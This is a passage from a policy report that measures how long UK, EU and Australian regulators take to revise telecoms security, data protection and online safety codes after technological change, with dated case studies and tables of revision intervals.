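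For example, the 2022 code called contractors who manage telecoms networks "prize targets" for attackers, and the new one calls them "prime targets". The same entry deletes "ideally" from the statement that these contractors should use the same security methods as the telecoms companies themselves. The code reserves "shall" for cases where there is probably only one workable solution, so "ideally shall" was an odd compromise. The deletion made the expectation stricter, much like the American workplace safety agency's "correction" of "should" to "shall".

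Many of the clarifications add examples. The regulations give special protection to "security critical functions", whose operation is likely to have a material effect on the network. Under the new text, automation tools and encryption will probably count, and a small mobile transmitter might. The department also rewrote the guidance on privileged access workstations, the locked-down computers staff use to administer a network, and organised it around eight principles. Companies had complained that the old version was hard to interpret.

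Other entries address changes in technology or attackers' methods. Under the new text, companies should decide which tasks suit automation, check the data that automated tools rely on, and consider how easily they could return to manual control. They should also look for signs of compromise in outgoing signalling traffic, the messages that networks exchange to connect calls and locate phones.

The new measures are easier to count than the edited paragraphs. In the government's response to the consultation, DSIT's *Proposals to update the Telecommunications Security Code of Practice 2022* (2026), there are 24 with their own numbers. Going by the department's stated reasons:

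- ten respond mainly to new technology or threats, such as attacks on application programming interfaces (APIs), through which programs exchange data;
- eleven clarify existing expectations or supply guidance that companies had asked for;
- three bring the code into line with an updated security framework or promote better risk assessment generally.

This division is approximate. Seven of the eleven changes concern privileged access workstations, and the department cited both advances in technology and requests from industry when explaining that rewrite. Counting these seven as technological changes would raise the first group from ten to seventeen.

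Companies and officials also disagreed about what counted as a clarification. DSIT proposed adding "mobile and fixed" to a signalling measure because it had always meant the measure to cover fixed networks. Some companies had read it differently and asked for more time. The department restored the old wording and put the addition into a new measure with a deadline of March 2028. It treated several other small amendments the same way where the original deadline had passed and the change would require extra work.

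### Three update lags

For three of the changes, the documents give enough dates to estimate the update lag.

An eSIM is a SIM whose contents a phone company can load or change remotely. The 2022 code already described eSIMs as in "an early phase of market adoption", so the technology is older than the code. An existing measure called for companies to check the suppliers of SIM cards with fixed contents, and the revision extended this to suppliers of every kind of SIM. The update lag for this gap was at least 43 months, and companies have until December 2028 to comply, six years after the first code. The gap was only partial because, under the 2022 code, only trustworthy services should already have been able to change an eSIM's contents.

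The 2022 code told companies to change default passwords but did not mention test networks. In its response, DSIT justified adding them by citing two incidents in 2024, at Microsoft and Cloudflare, which it said had shown the danger of poorly protected test systems. The new text took effect 18 to 30 months after the incidents, depending on when in 2024 the count starts, and the deadline is March 2028. The weakness was probably older than the incidents, so these figures are best read as minimum delays.

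In a "pre-positioning" attack, hackers gain secret access to a network so that they can disrupt it later. Ofcom (2026) named Salt Typhoon, a Chinese state-linked group that had targeted 80 countries, as the key threat to UK telecoms in the year to September 2025. The US cybersecurity agency published a technical advisory, to which the UK contributed, on 27 August 2025, one day before the consultation opened. Counting from the advisory gives a lag of less than 11 months, which understates the delay because the proposals already referred to attacks on American networks. Under one of the new measures, companies should periodically rebuild the systems most attractive to attackers from software known to be clean. The deadline for this measure is December 2029, more than four years after the advisory.

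The public's exposure to Salt Typhoon came partly from an out-of-date code and partly from slow compliance with measures already in it. According to Ofcom, the group exploited known vulnerabilities and old equipment still in use, and basic precautions would have helped to protect against its attacks. Ofcom also expected around half of the largest companies to miss the code's deadlines for controlling who can access their systems.

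### Why it took so long, and who benefits

The dates show which steps took up the time in this case, and the department explained what it gained by waiting. But a single revision cannot show how common each cause of delay is. This was also the code's first revision, so the wait for initial evidence may not recur, and security work is unusually secretive.

Ofcom and the NCSC collected possible improvements for "whenever government next reviews the Code", although Ofcom said it would raise anything urgent at once. If these improvements were identified at an even rate between the Code's first issue and the consultation, they waited an average of about 500 days for the consultation to begin. Adding the 320 days that followed gives an average lag of about 27 months.

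Unlike the Online Safety Act, section 105F has no shorter route for minor changes, so separate amendments would each need a consultation and 40 days in Parliament. This encourages bundling, but the most contentious parts of a package then delay the rest. The measure on SIM suppliers attracted little comment, and DSIT kept it as proposed, yet it was delayed while officials dealt with objections to much costlier measures on signalling.

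Companies benefit from having fewer versions to follow. Ofcom argued in 2024 that leaving the code unchanged would make companies more likely to complete the security programmes they had begun, which extend to 2028. The public also benefits if this means the work gets finished. But a known gap may stay open while officials wait for enough other changes to justify a revision.

**Consultation.** Some objections were in customers' interests as well as companies'. DSIT had proposed that companies restart network equipment at least once a month to remove malware that does not survive a restart. Respondents warned that restarts on that scale could interrupt service. DSIT settled for periodic restarts during routine updates, with more attention to high-risk equipment.

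Other concessions mainly saved companies money. The department had suggested that every two weeks companies review the reference data they use to recognise legitimate signalling traffic. It knew that some already did this weekly, but it replaced the suggestion with a frequency "commensurate to the risk". It also removed guidance on preventing criminals from taking over a customer's phone number, even though it rejected the argument that this was outside the code's scope.

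The consultation made it easier to weaken the draft than to strengthen it. When respondents asked for more measures on automation, tighter checks on APIs exposed to the internet, or a role for internal auditors, DSIT replied that it would be inappropriate to add them after consulting. This is fair to companies that had no chance to comment on them, but it leaves such ideas to a later revision. The department did, however, add a section on cloud providers in response to feedback.

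The 41 days in Parliament were a small part of the total, but the need for parliamentary scrutiny also affected what the code could contain. The code reproduces extracts from the NCSC's Cyber Assessment Framework, a guide to judging how well an organisation manages cyber risk. The 2022 code used a version from April 2022. The NCSC then updated the framework several times, most recently on 6 August 2025, but none of these updates reached the code until July 2026.

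Some respondents wanted companies to check for new versions every year. DSIT refused to refer to a "live" version because the code's content could then change without going back to Parliament. Its approach also lets companies find what the code expects in one document. For encryption, however, the department replaced a named method and minimum key length with references to outside guidance that can change.

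The transition periods will cause the longest delays. DSIT had proposed a deadline of December 2028 for most of the new measures. Many companies said that costs would be much lower if they could spread the work over a longer period, and some wanted no new deadlines before March 2030. DSIT moved the deadline for eight of these measures to December 2029. This added a year, which is longer than the consultation, redrafting and parliamentary stages took together.

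A deadline three and a half years away gives companies time to buy equipment and train staff within their normal budgets. Customers bear the risk until then, although the code encourages companies to act sooner where they can.

Ofcom avoided some of these delays by dealing with one threat outside the code. Some UK companies leased out "Global Titles", the addresses that give access to the worldwide mobile signalling network, and attackers used these addresses to track phones and intercept messages. Ofcom knew of the risk before October 2022. It concluded that the code was unlikely to solve the problem, partly because it does not apply to the smallest companies. Ofcom proposed a ban on leasing in July 2024, under its separate powers over telephone numbers, and announced the ban in April 2025, four months before the consultation on the code began.

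The revised code may soon change again. The *Telecommunications (Security) Act 2021* requires the government to publish a review of the whole regime within five years of the Act's passage, by November 2026. DSIT opened its *Call for evidence on the impact and effectiveness of Sections 1 to 13* (2026) on 17 August, less than five weeks after issuing the new code.

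## Data protection codes and guidance

The telecoms code has been revised only once. Data protection has a longer record, with one regulator revising several documents under different procedures. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) enforced data protection law in the UK until 30 September 2026, when the Information Commission took over. According to DCMS's *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator* (2026), the regulator's governance changed but its role and powers did not. The new body still uses the initials ICO.

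Data protection law consists largely of general principles, such as the duty to use personal data fairly and transparently. Since 2018, most of these principles have come from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an EU law that the UK kept in its own version after Brexit. The ICO explains the principles in guidance, which it can change on its own authority, and in statutory codes, which must go through Parliament.

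Neither kind of document provides a safe harbour. Under the Data Protection Act 2018, courts and the ICO must take a statutory code into account where it appears relevant, but a breach of the code does not in itself make anyone liable. An obsolete provision does less harm than it would in one of Ofcom's online safety codes, because following it does not guarantee compliance with the law and a court can treat it as irrelevant.

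### Three revised documents

| Document | Earlier version | Next version | Revision interval | Age of current version on 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data sharing code | 11 May 2011 | 5 October 2021 | 10 years 5 months | 5 years 2 months |
| Anonymisation | 20 November 2012 | 28 March 2025 | 12 years 4 months | 1 year 8 months |
| AI and data protection | 2020 | 15 March 2023 | about 2½ years | 3 years 9 months |

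Most of these dates come from the ICO. The date of the 2012 anonymisation document comes from the law firm Hunton (2012), and the year of the first AI guidance comes from the law blog Inside Privacy. The blog dates the AI update to 29 March 2023, two weeks later than the ICO does.

The ages in the last column are censored because the ICO has not yet replaced any of the current versions. It has put the data sharing code and the AI guidance under review because of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which amended data protection law.

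### The data sharing code

The *Coroners and Justice Act 2009* amended the data protection law of the time to require the first data sharing code, with effect from 1 February 2010. The ICO opened a 12-week consultation that October (ICO, *Consultation on the first ever UK code of practice on data sharing*, 2010) and published the code 15 months after the duty began. The code covered, for example, local authorities sharing information with the health service (ICO, *UK code of practice on data sharing launched*, 2011).

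The replacement took much longer. The 2018 Act required a new code from 25 May 2018. In a press release, the ICO (2020) listed the main steps: a call for views in 2018, a consultation on a draft in July 2019, and submission to the Secretary of State on 17 December 2020. The minister then had to lay the code before Parliament as soon as reasonably practicable, and did so five months later.

The ICO's *About this code* (2021) gives the remaining dates. The minister laid the code on 18 May 2021, after a wait of 152 days. The ICO issued it 119 days later, on 14 September, and it came into force 21 days after that, on 5 October. Parliament again had 40 days, not counting longer recesses. Organisations waited 40 months from the start of the duty for a code that reflected the new law. Nearly ten of those months came after the ICO had finished its text.

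Until then the only data sharing code was the one from 2011. It predated the GDPR's accountability principle, under which organisations must be able to show that they comply, and the requirement to keep records of how they use personal data. In her foreword to the ICO's *Data sharing*, the Information Commissioner wrote that the amount of data collected and the technology for sharing it had changed "enormously" since 2011. She did not name a particular technology, so the interval of more than ten years is not a reliable measure of how long the code took to catch up with technological change.

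The ICO described the 2021 code as "not readily updatable" because of its statutory status. It put links to other guidance in boxes that are not part of the code, so it can change those links without going back to Parliament.

### Anonymisation and re-identification

Organisations anonymise personal data by removing whatever identifies people. If they succeed, data protection law no longer applies, and they can publish or share the data much more freely. But someone may be able to identify the people by combining the data with other sources.

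Latanya Sweeney showed in the late 1990s, as a graduate student at MIT, that people can be identified from medical records that omit their names. *Privacy, ethics, and data access* (2018) recounts that she matched each patient's date of birth, sex and zip code with the public voter register, which listed the same details alongside names. This let her find the records of the governor of Massachusetts. *Big Data Privacy in Emerging Market Fintech and Financial Services* (2023) lists later cases, including the re-identification of Netflix customers in 2008.

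This research was available when the ICO wrote its 2012 anonymisation code. According to Pinsent Masons' *Anonymising personal data need not guarantee privacy, says ICO*, the code allowed organisations to disclose anonymised data even if there was a "remote" chance that someone could match it with other information and identify people. Hunton reported that the code's recommendations were meant to give a "reasonable degree of confidence" that disclosure would not lead to people being identified.

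Evidence about when the risk of identification was remote kept changing. *Big Data Privacy* describes a study of mobile phone records in which four places and times were enough to single out 95% of people. It also cites research from 2018 that re-identified people in hospital data prepared to the standard of the US health privacy law, and a similar result from 2020 with data from clinical drug studies. The update lag was between six and seven years from the 2018 research and four to five years from the 2020 result. Both figures may be too low, because they assume that the 2025 guidance deals with these findings, and it discusses the risk of identification in general terms.

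Much of the delay in revising the anonymisation guidance came after work on the new text was public. Taylor Wessing, a law firm, dates the first draft to May 2021, 46 months before the final version. The data sharing code took about 27 months from first draft to coming into force, including almost ten months with the minister and Parliament. The anonymisation guidance took longer, even though the ICO could revise it without approval from either.

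The central test also stayed much the same. The ICO's first draft chapter repeated the phrase "reasonable degree of confidence". Under the final text, set out in the ICO's *About this guidance* (2025), organisations should reduce the risk of identification to a "sufficiently remote level". The new material explains how to judge that risk, with case studies and advice on free text, images and audio as well as tables of figures. The revision may have changed little for organisations already following the research, but it could require considerably more work from those that relied on the 2012 examples.

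Researchers have since found a new way to attack anonymised text. In December 2025 the AI company Anthropic published interviews with professionals about how they used AI. The following month, *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* (2026) described using AI agents, which carry out tasks with some independence, to re-identify participants. In October, *AgentDoxx* (2026) reported a broader test of agents that can search the web. It warns that the models used are publicly available and easy to exploit. It also stresses that the matches remain uncertain even after human checks, because the interviews had no identity labels to check them against.

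The lag for this change is already about eleven months. The ICO could address the change in the separate guidance it is drafting on anonymising data for research. The ICO's *Technology*, a list of guidance in development, gives winter 2026 as the publication date.

### The AI guidance and generative AI

Generative AI systems produce text, images or other material after training on very large amounts of data, much of it personal. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. The ICO published a revised version of its AI guidance 105 days later, but the list of changes suggests that the revision was not a quick response to ChatGPT.

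The ICO's *Guidance on AI and data protection* attributes the update to companies' requests for clearer requirements on fairness and to the ICO's promise to help organisations adopt new technologies while protecting the public. The update added chapters on fairness and transparency, material on the inferences that AI systems make about people, and an annex on how bias can arise at each stage of building a system. It also added terms such as "decision tree" and "target variable" to the glossary. These terms suit systems that score or sort people, such as those used to choose which job applicants to interview. The listed additions do not mention generative AI.

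The guidance document has an update lag of at least four years for generative AI, and the lag is still growing. A simple count would reset the lag to zero at the March 2023 revision, even though that revision did not cover generative AI, the most important recent development in its field.

The regulator did address generative AI during those four years. Allen & Overy's *Your 2023 Wrapped* notes that in June 2023 the ICO warned businesses to consider the risks to personal data before adopting generative AI. The ICO consulted on the subject during 2024 and published its conclusions that December, about two years after ChatGPT's release. Rijo's *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence* (2026) reports that by October 2026 the ICO described its existing guidance as covering both generative AI and foundation models, the large models on which many products are built.

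A regulator can publish advice sooner by spreading it over several documents, but organisations then have to piece together its position. Someone who sees the date March 2023 on the main AI guidance could reasonably assume that it takes ChatGPT into account.

### New law as a trigger

The ICO can revise its documents quickly in response to changes in technology. In 2017 it updated a paper on big data after two and a half years. Pedder (2017), its interim head of policy, explained in *AI, machine learning and personal data* that big data was becoming normal for many organisations and that artificial intelligence had reached products such as virtual assistants and smart cars. However, the updated document was a discussion paper, which carried less weight than a code.

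New law is the more common trigger for the more formal documents. Acts of Parliament led to the 2011 and 2021 versions of the data sharing code. The 2018 Act also required the children's code, which covers the design of online services that children are likely to use. The 2025 Act led the ICO to redraft its guidance on automated decisions, as its *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) explains, and to put other documents under review.

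The trigger is less clear in the two remaining cases. Requests from industry prompted the 2023 AI update, but companies needed help because of new technology. The anonymisation guidance followed a new statute, a European court ruling and years of re-identification research, and the ICO did not attribute it to any one of them. If the 2018 Act was the trigger, it was a weak one, because the 2012 text stayed in place for almost seven years after the law changed.

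The count slightly overstates the role of legislation, because a statutory code exists only where Parliament or a minister has asked for one. It still shows a difference from the American agencies that Wagner and colleagues studied, which usually revised rules without a formal outside request.

New law can also delay revisions prompted by technology. In *Our plans for new and updated guidance*, the ICO says that work arising from the 2025 Act forced it to give other guidance lower priority. Even guidance required by the Act has been delayed. An earlier ICO list scheduled the final text on automated decisions for spring 2026, and the later list moved it to winter. A regulator with a fixed number of drafters has to update the section numbers in advice that is still correct before it can work on guidance for a new technology.

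### The statutory code on AI and automated decisions

The 2025 Act lets a minister order the ICO to write a code on any kind of personal data use. The first order concerns AI and automated decision-making, which covers significant decisions about people made without meaningful human involvement, such as an automatic refusal of credit.

By late 2026 the ICO had not published the code. It had promised one within a year in its June 2025 strategy, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. In February 2026 another firm, Slaughter and May, said the exact timing was still unclear. According to Digital Watch's *Data Protection Act regulations bring AI code requirement into force* (2026), the minister's regulations came into force on 12 May 2026, so the ICO's duty to start work on the code began eleven months after its promise.

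The ICO had used some of that time to prepare. From 31 March to 29 May 2026, it consulted on the draft guidance about automated decisions, which will feed into the code (ICO, 2026). On 8 October it issued a 37-page call for evidence on AI agents, with responses due by 20 November. Rijo traces the earlier steps: an internal study with other regulators in summer 2025, a call for views, and two reports in early 2026. This is an unusually full public record of how a regulator came to pay attention to a technology. More than a year passed between the first study and the call for evidence, and there was still no public sign that a code dealing with agents was being drafted.

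The ICO set out its current expectations under each heading of the call for evidence. Companies can act on these now, but they may have to make changes when the final text appears.

Arnold & Porter's *UK ICO's New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code of Practice* (2026) expects the code to take effect in 2027. Before then the ICO has to:

- consult the Secretary of State and, as it sees fit, trade associations and the people whose data are at stake;
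- publish a draft and appoint a panel of experts and people likely to be affected;
- consider the panel's report, publish the altered draft and explain any recommendation it rejects;
- publish an assessment of the code's likely effects;
- submit the final text to the minister, who lays it before Parliament for 40 days.

The code then comes into force 21 days after the ICO issues it. If the last stages take 292 days, as they did for the data sharing code, the ICO would have to submit its final text by mid-March 2027 for the code to take effect that year.

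The 2025 Act introduced the panel and impact assessment requirements for all of the ICO's statutory data protection codes and for amendments to them. Unlike the Online Safety Act, it provides no general faster procedure for minor changes. The same Act that gave the ICO a code on a fast-moving technology therefore made its codes slower to amend. However, a panel can spot unworkable advice before thousands of organisations follow it. A minister can exempt amendments to the AI code from panel review, but the 2026 regulations only removed national security matters from the panel's remit.

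The government left AI undefined to try to limit the need for amendments. Beyond the Vote (2026), summarising correspondence with a parliamentary committee, reports that this was meant to give the ICO discretion as the technology changes. The ICO can therefore cover whatever counts as AI when it writes the first version. Specific advice on later systems will still have to wait for an amendment.

### Opinions and industry codes in the EU

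The EU's main text on anonymisation dates from 2014, two years after the ICO's first. The Article 29 Working Party, a committee of national regulators, issued it as an opinion under the law that preceded the GDPR. It names three risks: an attacker may single out one person's record, link records about the same person in different datasets, or infer something about a person from the rest of the data. *Contrastive Learning-Based privacy metrics in Tabular Synthetic Datasets* (2025) still used these risks as its starting point.

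The opinion stayed in circulation even after the GDPR took effect in 2018 and the European Data Protection Board succeeded the Working Party. The 2016 decision by the EU's highest court in the case of Patrick Breyer did not settle matters either. It took account of whether identification was legally and practically feasible, which Research Live (2022) contrasts with the Working Party's "close-to-zero" approach to risk. The Norwegian and Irish regulators issued their own guidance in 2017 and 2019. Such national guidance fills a gap, but it can differ from country to country. McDermott Will & Emery's *What ICO guidance on anonymization means for health orgs* describes the ICO's 2025 guidance as less cautious than the approach of some European regulators.

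The Board acted faster on AI models once Ireland's regulator requested an opinion in September 2024, adopting it that December. It concluded that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous. A developer that wants to treat its model as anonymous must show that the chance of extracting personal data from it is insignificant.

The update lag was about two years from ChatGPT's release, much the same as for the ICO's conclusions on generative AI. The process time was only about three and a half months, so most of the lag came before the request. The GDPR gives the Board eight weeks to issue such opinions, which it can extend by six weeks. The drawback of this speed is that the opinion leaves many questions for national regulators to decide case by case.

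Industry codes have been slower. Article 40 of the GDPR allows trade associations to write codes for their sectors and submit them to a national regulator. If a code covers several countries, the Board must also give an opinion. Regulators approved the first codes of that kind, for cloud computing companies, in mid-2021, three years after the GDPR took effect. An association must seek approval again to amend its code, so a sector cannot count on updating its code quickly.

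### The case for relying on principles

Regulators argue that late documents left no one unprotected, because the law's principles applied throughout. The ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), a report on online advertising, found that language models and AI agents "don't create a new set of data protection requirements". Organisations remain responsible for what their systems do with personal data, however much they automate.

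The ICO's enforcement work gives this argument some support. In October 2026 it announced that ten AI developers had changed their data practices (Stan, 2026, *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents*). The regulator obtained those changes without a finished AI code. Richard Nevinson of the ICO applied the same reasoning to agents, saying that "autonomy is not an excuse for poor compliance".

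For anonymisation, the reply is largely right about the law. A test based on whether the chance of identification is remote becomes stricter as attacks improve, even if its wording stays the same. But organisations had to find out for themselves that attacks had improved, and a small charity or local council is unlikely to read the research. Mistakes are also hard to reverse, because others can keep copies of a published dataset even after the guidance is revised.

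The argument is weaker for generative AI. The principles covered ChatGPT from its first day, but they did not make clear how a developer could lawfully train a model on personal data from the web, or how someone could get a false statement about themselves corrected. Developers had to choose an answer before the ICO published its own, and retraining a large model afterwards is expensive. Even in *AdTech 3.0*, the ICO reports that organisations wanted clearer expectations about how to meet established requirements.

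## Online safety codes

When the ICO's guidance is out of date, the ICO can still enforce the principles behind it. Ofcom has less freedom because its online safety codes are safe harbours, but it began amending its codes much sooner than the ICO did. Ofcom's first illegal content codes took effect on 17 March 2025, and by early November 2026 two amendments were in force.

### How Ofcom amends a code

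After consultation, Ofcom sends an amendment to the Secretary of State, and it then goes to Parliament for 40 days. The amendment takes effect 21 days after Ofcom issues it. The Act requires Ofcom to keep its codes under review but sets no review cycle.

The first codes took almost 17 months from the passing of the Act. Ofcom published proposals shortly after October 2023 and its decisions on 16 December 2024, according to its *Statement* (2024). The codes on protecting children followed on 25 July 2025, according to Ofcom's *Important dates for online safety compliance*.

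By then Ofcom was already consulting on additions to both sets of codes. It had opened the consultation on 30 June 2025, 105 days after the first codes took effect. In *Pushing platforms to go further* (2025), Ofcom wrote that "online harms and technology evolve quickly". The proposed additions covered livestreaming, recommendation systems and automated detection of illegal content, among many other things.

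### Three amendments compared

Ofcom later took two measures out of the package and decided on them early, one on intimate images shared without consent and the other on public safety crises. In 2026 it also consulted separately on two offences that the government had moved to the Act's priority list.

| Step | Intimate images | Crisis response | New priority offences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultation | 30 June to 20 October 2025 | 30 June to 20 October 2025 | 24 March to 24 April 2026 |
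| Submitted to the minister | 15 May 2026 | 12 June 2026 | After 25 June 2026 |
| Decision published | 18 May 2026 | 9 June 2026 | 25 June 2026 |
| Laid before Parliament | 1 June 2026 | 18 June 2026 | – |
| Issued | 9 September 2026 | 12 October 2026 | – |
| In force | 30 September 2026 | 2 November 2026 | Apparently not by 20 November 2026 |
| Days from start of consultation to decision | 322 | 344 | 93 |
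| Days from start of consultation to effect | 457 | 490 | More than 240 |

The dates of issue come from Reed Smith's *UK Online Safety Act 2023*, a law firm's running record of the regime.

**Intimate images.** The new measure uses hash matching, in which software turns an image into a digital fingerprint, called a hash, and compares it with a database of hashes of known abusive images. Ofcom's *Draft amendments to Illegal content Codes of Practice for user-to-user services* (2026) recommends a form of hash matching that can also recognise altered copies. The measure applies to large services with at least a medium risk of intimate image abuse, and to smaller high-risk services that specialise in pornography, store or share files, or have more than 700,000 monthly UK users. A companion amendment covers large general search engines.

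The first codes already recommended hash matching for child sexual abuse material, and the amendment extended the recommendation to intimate images. The Act's duties covered intimate images from the start, but for 562 days a provider could follow the code without checking for known ones.

Ofcom's *Stopping illegal content going viral in a crisis* (2026) explains the second amendment by citing the riots that online content fuelled after the murder of three girls in Southport in July 2024. Providers covered by the amendment should now have a written plan for a sudden rise in such content, set up a temporary response team when a crisis occurs and analyse their performance afterwards. Large platforms should also give the police a dedicated channel.

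The amendment took effect about 27 months after the riots. Ofcom had published its first draft codes before the riots and decided the final text less than five months after them. Adding a new measure at that point would probably have required another consultation and delayed the whole code.

### What prompted the fast track

Ofcom originally planned to decide the whole package in autumn 2026. In February 2026 it moved the intimate-image decision forward to May, citing the "urgent need for better online protections for women and girls". DSIT's *Explanatory Memorandum to Draft Amendments to the Illegal Content Codes of Practice* adds a political reason. Ministers, Parliament and campaigners had taken a strong interest in the subject, and the Prime Minister publicly promised new duties for platforms that month.

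The promise came soon after a scandal over Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. Around the start of 2026, users of the social network X used Grok to produce sexualised images of real people, including children. Ofcom opened an investigation into X that January. The timing suggests that the scandal added to the pressure for quick action, although DSIT does not mention Grok.

Ofcom had proposed the measure six months earlier, so Grok cannot have been its origin. Hash matching is also poorly suited to what happened on X, because a newly generated image has no hash in any database. The technology can stop copies only after someone has identified the original. Ofcom presented hash matching as one part of a wider response, alongside new laws that ban "nudification" tools and require platforms to remove reported images within 48 hours.

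In February Ofcom still planned to leave its decision on the crisis measure until autumn, but it then brought that decision forward as well. Ofcom (2023), in a roadmap it last updated in July 2026, cited how quickly harm spreads in a crisis. DSIT's *Explanatory Memorandum* (2026) again refers to political and public interest, this time since the Southport murders. Neither document mentions a new event, so Ofcom accelerated the work in response to riots that had happened almost two years earlier.

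### From submission to effect

The intimate-image amendment took effect 138 days after Ofcom submitted it, and the crisis amendment took effect after 143 days. In both cases, this was nearly a third of the time from the opening of the consultation to the amendment taking effect. The two fixed periods add up to only 61 days.

The minister caused little of the delay. He took 17 days to lay the intimate-image draft before Parliament and six to lay the crisis draft, compared with 152 for the ICO's data sharing code. Parliament's summer recess held up the crisis draft, as Ofcom had expected.

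The minister laid the intimate-image draft on 1 June, two days before the revised telecoms security code, whose 40 days ended on 12 July. On the same count, Parliament's time to reject the intimate-image draft ran out around 10 July, so the recess does not explain why Ofcom did not issue the amendment until 9 September. The two-month delay gave companies longer to install the technology, but the amendment missed the summer start Ofcom had hoped for in February.

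Ofcom enforced the final text quickly. It opened an enforcement programme on the day it issued the amendment, and on 26 October, less than four weeks after the measure took effect, it began investigating two adult services. By then it had contacted 25 high-risk services, according to Ofcom's *Enforcement programme into measures being taken by services to prevent users from* (2026). Several were adopting StopNCII, a shared database of hashes, and several others had blocked UK users. The general duty had already applied to these services for 18 months, so their response suggests that the lack of a specific measure had mattered.

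### Why the new offences took less time

In December 2025 the government made two existing crimes priority offences, which carry stricter duties for providers. One is encouraging or assisting serious self-harm. The other is cyberflashing, which is sending an image of genitals to cause distress or for sexual gratification. Ofcom decided how to change its codes 93 days after opening a consultation.

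Ofcom could move quickly because it proposed no new measures. Its *New priority offences* (2026) explains that the amendment applies existing measures to the two offences. For example, more services should let users block other accounts or disable comments. Providers already had most of the necessary systems, so Ofcom expected the extra costs to be limited. Computer Weekly described the changes as mainly administrative.

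The consultation lasted a month and drew 16 responses. The 2025 consultation had lasted 16 weeks and covered a large package, with about 50 organisations commenting on the intimate-image measure alone. Ofcom also did not have to justify acting, because the Act requires it to consult on updates whenever the government changes the list of offences.

Ofcom moved quickly partly by leaving out some measures. When three organisations asked for additional measures against cyberflashing, Ofcom replied that it had prioritised getting the new offences into the framework as soon as possible.

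In this modest amendment, Ofcom merged suicide and self-harm into one kind of harm because their risk factors overlap. Samaritans and the Online Safety Act Network pointed out that some of the code's measures apply only to services with several kinds of risk. A small forum at risk of hosting both suicide and self-harm content, but nothing else illegal, would now count as having only one risk, so those measures would not apply to it. Ofcom answered that few such services exist.

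Despite the early decision, the code changes for the new offences were apparently still not in force by 20 November 2026, more than ten months after the law changed. The offences joined the priority list on 8 January 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Online Safety Act priority offences amendment regulations 2025*. Ofcom's *Online safety regulatory documents* lists new versions of the codes on 30 September and 2 November, which match the other two amendments, and no further versions by 20 November.

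Ofcom could update its guidance much faster. On 25 June, the day of its decision, it published new versions of the documents that help providers assess risks and recognise illegal content. Providers then had to assess their risk of cyberflashing while the code's measures against it had not yet been approved.

### The remaining decisions

Ofcom met its autumn deadline for the rest of the 2025 proposals, announcing its decisions on 16 November 2026, 504 days after opening the main consultation. DCMS's *Updates to the Illegal Content and Protection of Children Codes of Practice* (2026) shows that Ofcom submitted the drafts that day. The minister laid them at once, as Murray (2026) told Parliament in *Updates to Ofcom's Online Safety Codes of Practice*. The drafts amend four codes and add a new one on proactive technologies, which are tools that search for illegal content before anyone reports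 it.

Ofcom's *Statement* (2026) focuses mainly on child protection. It recommends that certain providers use technology that can detect previously unidentified child sexual abuse images, ban users who share child sexual abuse material, and keep illegal content out of children's recommended feeds. Other measures cover hash matching for terrorist content and sanctions against users who post illegal material.

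A 40-day period starting on 16 November would end on 25 December. The measures take effect 21 days after issue, so they could not take effect before mid-January 2027 even if Parliament had no recess, and the Christmas break will delay them further.

Ofcom fast-tracked the intimate-image measure, deciding it six months before the rest of the package. The measure took effect at least three and a half months earlier than it would have with the package. There is no sign that this delayed the other decisions, since they came in the season Ofcom had promised.

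### AI chatbots

The Act covers services where users can encounter other users' content and services that include a search engine. A chatbot may be covered if it searches the web or if people can share its output with other users on the service. A private conversation between one person and a chatbot generally is not covered. Ofcom cannot extend the Act to such conversations by amending a code, because a code only sets out ways to meet duties the Act already imposes.

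Ofcom can still collect evidence, and in June 2026 it added research on AI chatbots to the suicide and self-harm chapter of its Register of Risks, which providers use when assessing their own services. In October it considered whether to recommend adding chatbot content to the Act's categories of content harmful to children. According to Reed Smith, it decided against this for now because new legislation might cover the subject.

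Ofcom reported on 24 November 2026, in a research release listed under *Safety technology*, that eight in ten UK children were using AI chatbots, compared with two-thirds of adults. That was four years after ChatGPT's release. For one-to-one chatbots, most of the delay in updating the codes comes from the statute, which was supposed to be general enough to last.

### The EU's codes on hate speech and disinformation

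The EU's codes on hate speech and disinformation began as voluntary agreements with technology companies. Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube agreed the hate speech code with the European Commission in May 2016, promising to review most valid reports of illegal hate speech within 24 hours. More than eight and a half years later, in January 2025, a revised code replaced it as a code of conduct under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's main law on online platforms. Companies that sign the revised code aim to review within 24 hours at least two-thirds of the reports they receive from specialist monitoring organisations.

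Platforms and advertising bodies signed the disinformation code in October 2018. The Commission assessed it in September 2020 and found that it had gaps in coverage and was applied unevenly. In May 2021 the Commission published guidance on how to strengthen the code, and the signatories agreed a much longer text in June 2022. The revised code came 21 months after the assessment and 13 months after the guidance.

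The latest change affected the code's legal status more than its contents. In February 2025 the Commission and the board of national regulators endorsed it as a code of conduct under the DSA, effective 1 July. Independent auditors must now check each year whether the largest platforms that signed it keep their commitments.

The 2022 text included a commitment on AI-generated and manipulated content, such as deepfakes, more than five months before ChatGPT appeared. In June 2023 Věra Jourová, a vice-president of the Commission, asked the signatories to start labelling AI-generated content, which they could do without agreeing a new code. The Commission could not require them to do so because membership was voluntary, as it remains under the DSA. Twitter had left the code the previous month.

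### Australia's industry codes

In Australia, industry bodies write the main online safety codes, and a regulator called the eSafety Commissioner decides whether to register them. Companies must comply with registered codes. If the industry's draft is inadequate, the Commissioner can impose a standard instead.

The search engine code shows that the power to refuse can be useful. While the industry was drafting the code, Microsoft and Google announced that they would add generative AI to their search engines. In June 2023 the Commissioner, Julie Inman Grant, held the draft back because it did not deal with this change. She registered a revised version that September, and it took effect in March 2024. The update lag was about 13 months, measured from February 2023, when Microsoft launched a chatbot in its search engine, Bing.

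Timing helped because the code was not yet in force, so the industry could not rely on an old text while it negotiated a new one. If Microsoft had launched its chatbot a year later, the same change would have required replacing a registered code.

Australia also has a voluntary code on disinformation, run by the technology trade body DIGI. DIGI published it in February 2021, with a first review due after a year. The review itself took time, so DIGI released the revised version 22 months after the original, in December 2022.

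### Intervals and triggers

| Code | Earlier version | Next version | Revision interval | Main trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ofcom, illegal content (services with users' posts) | March 2025 | September 2026 | 18 months | Intimate image abuse and political pressure |
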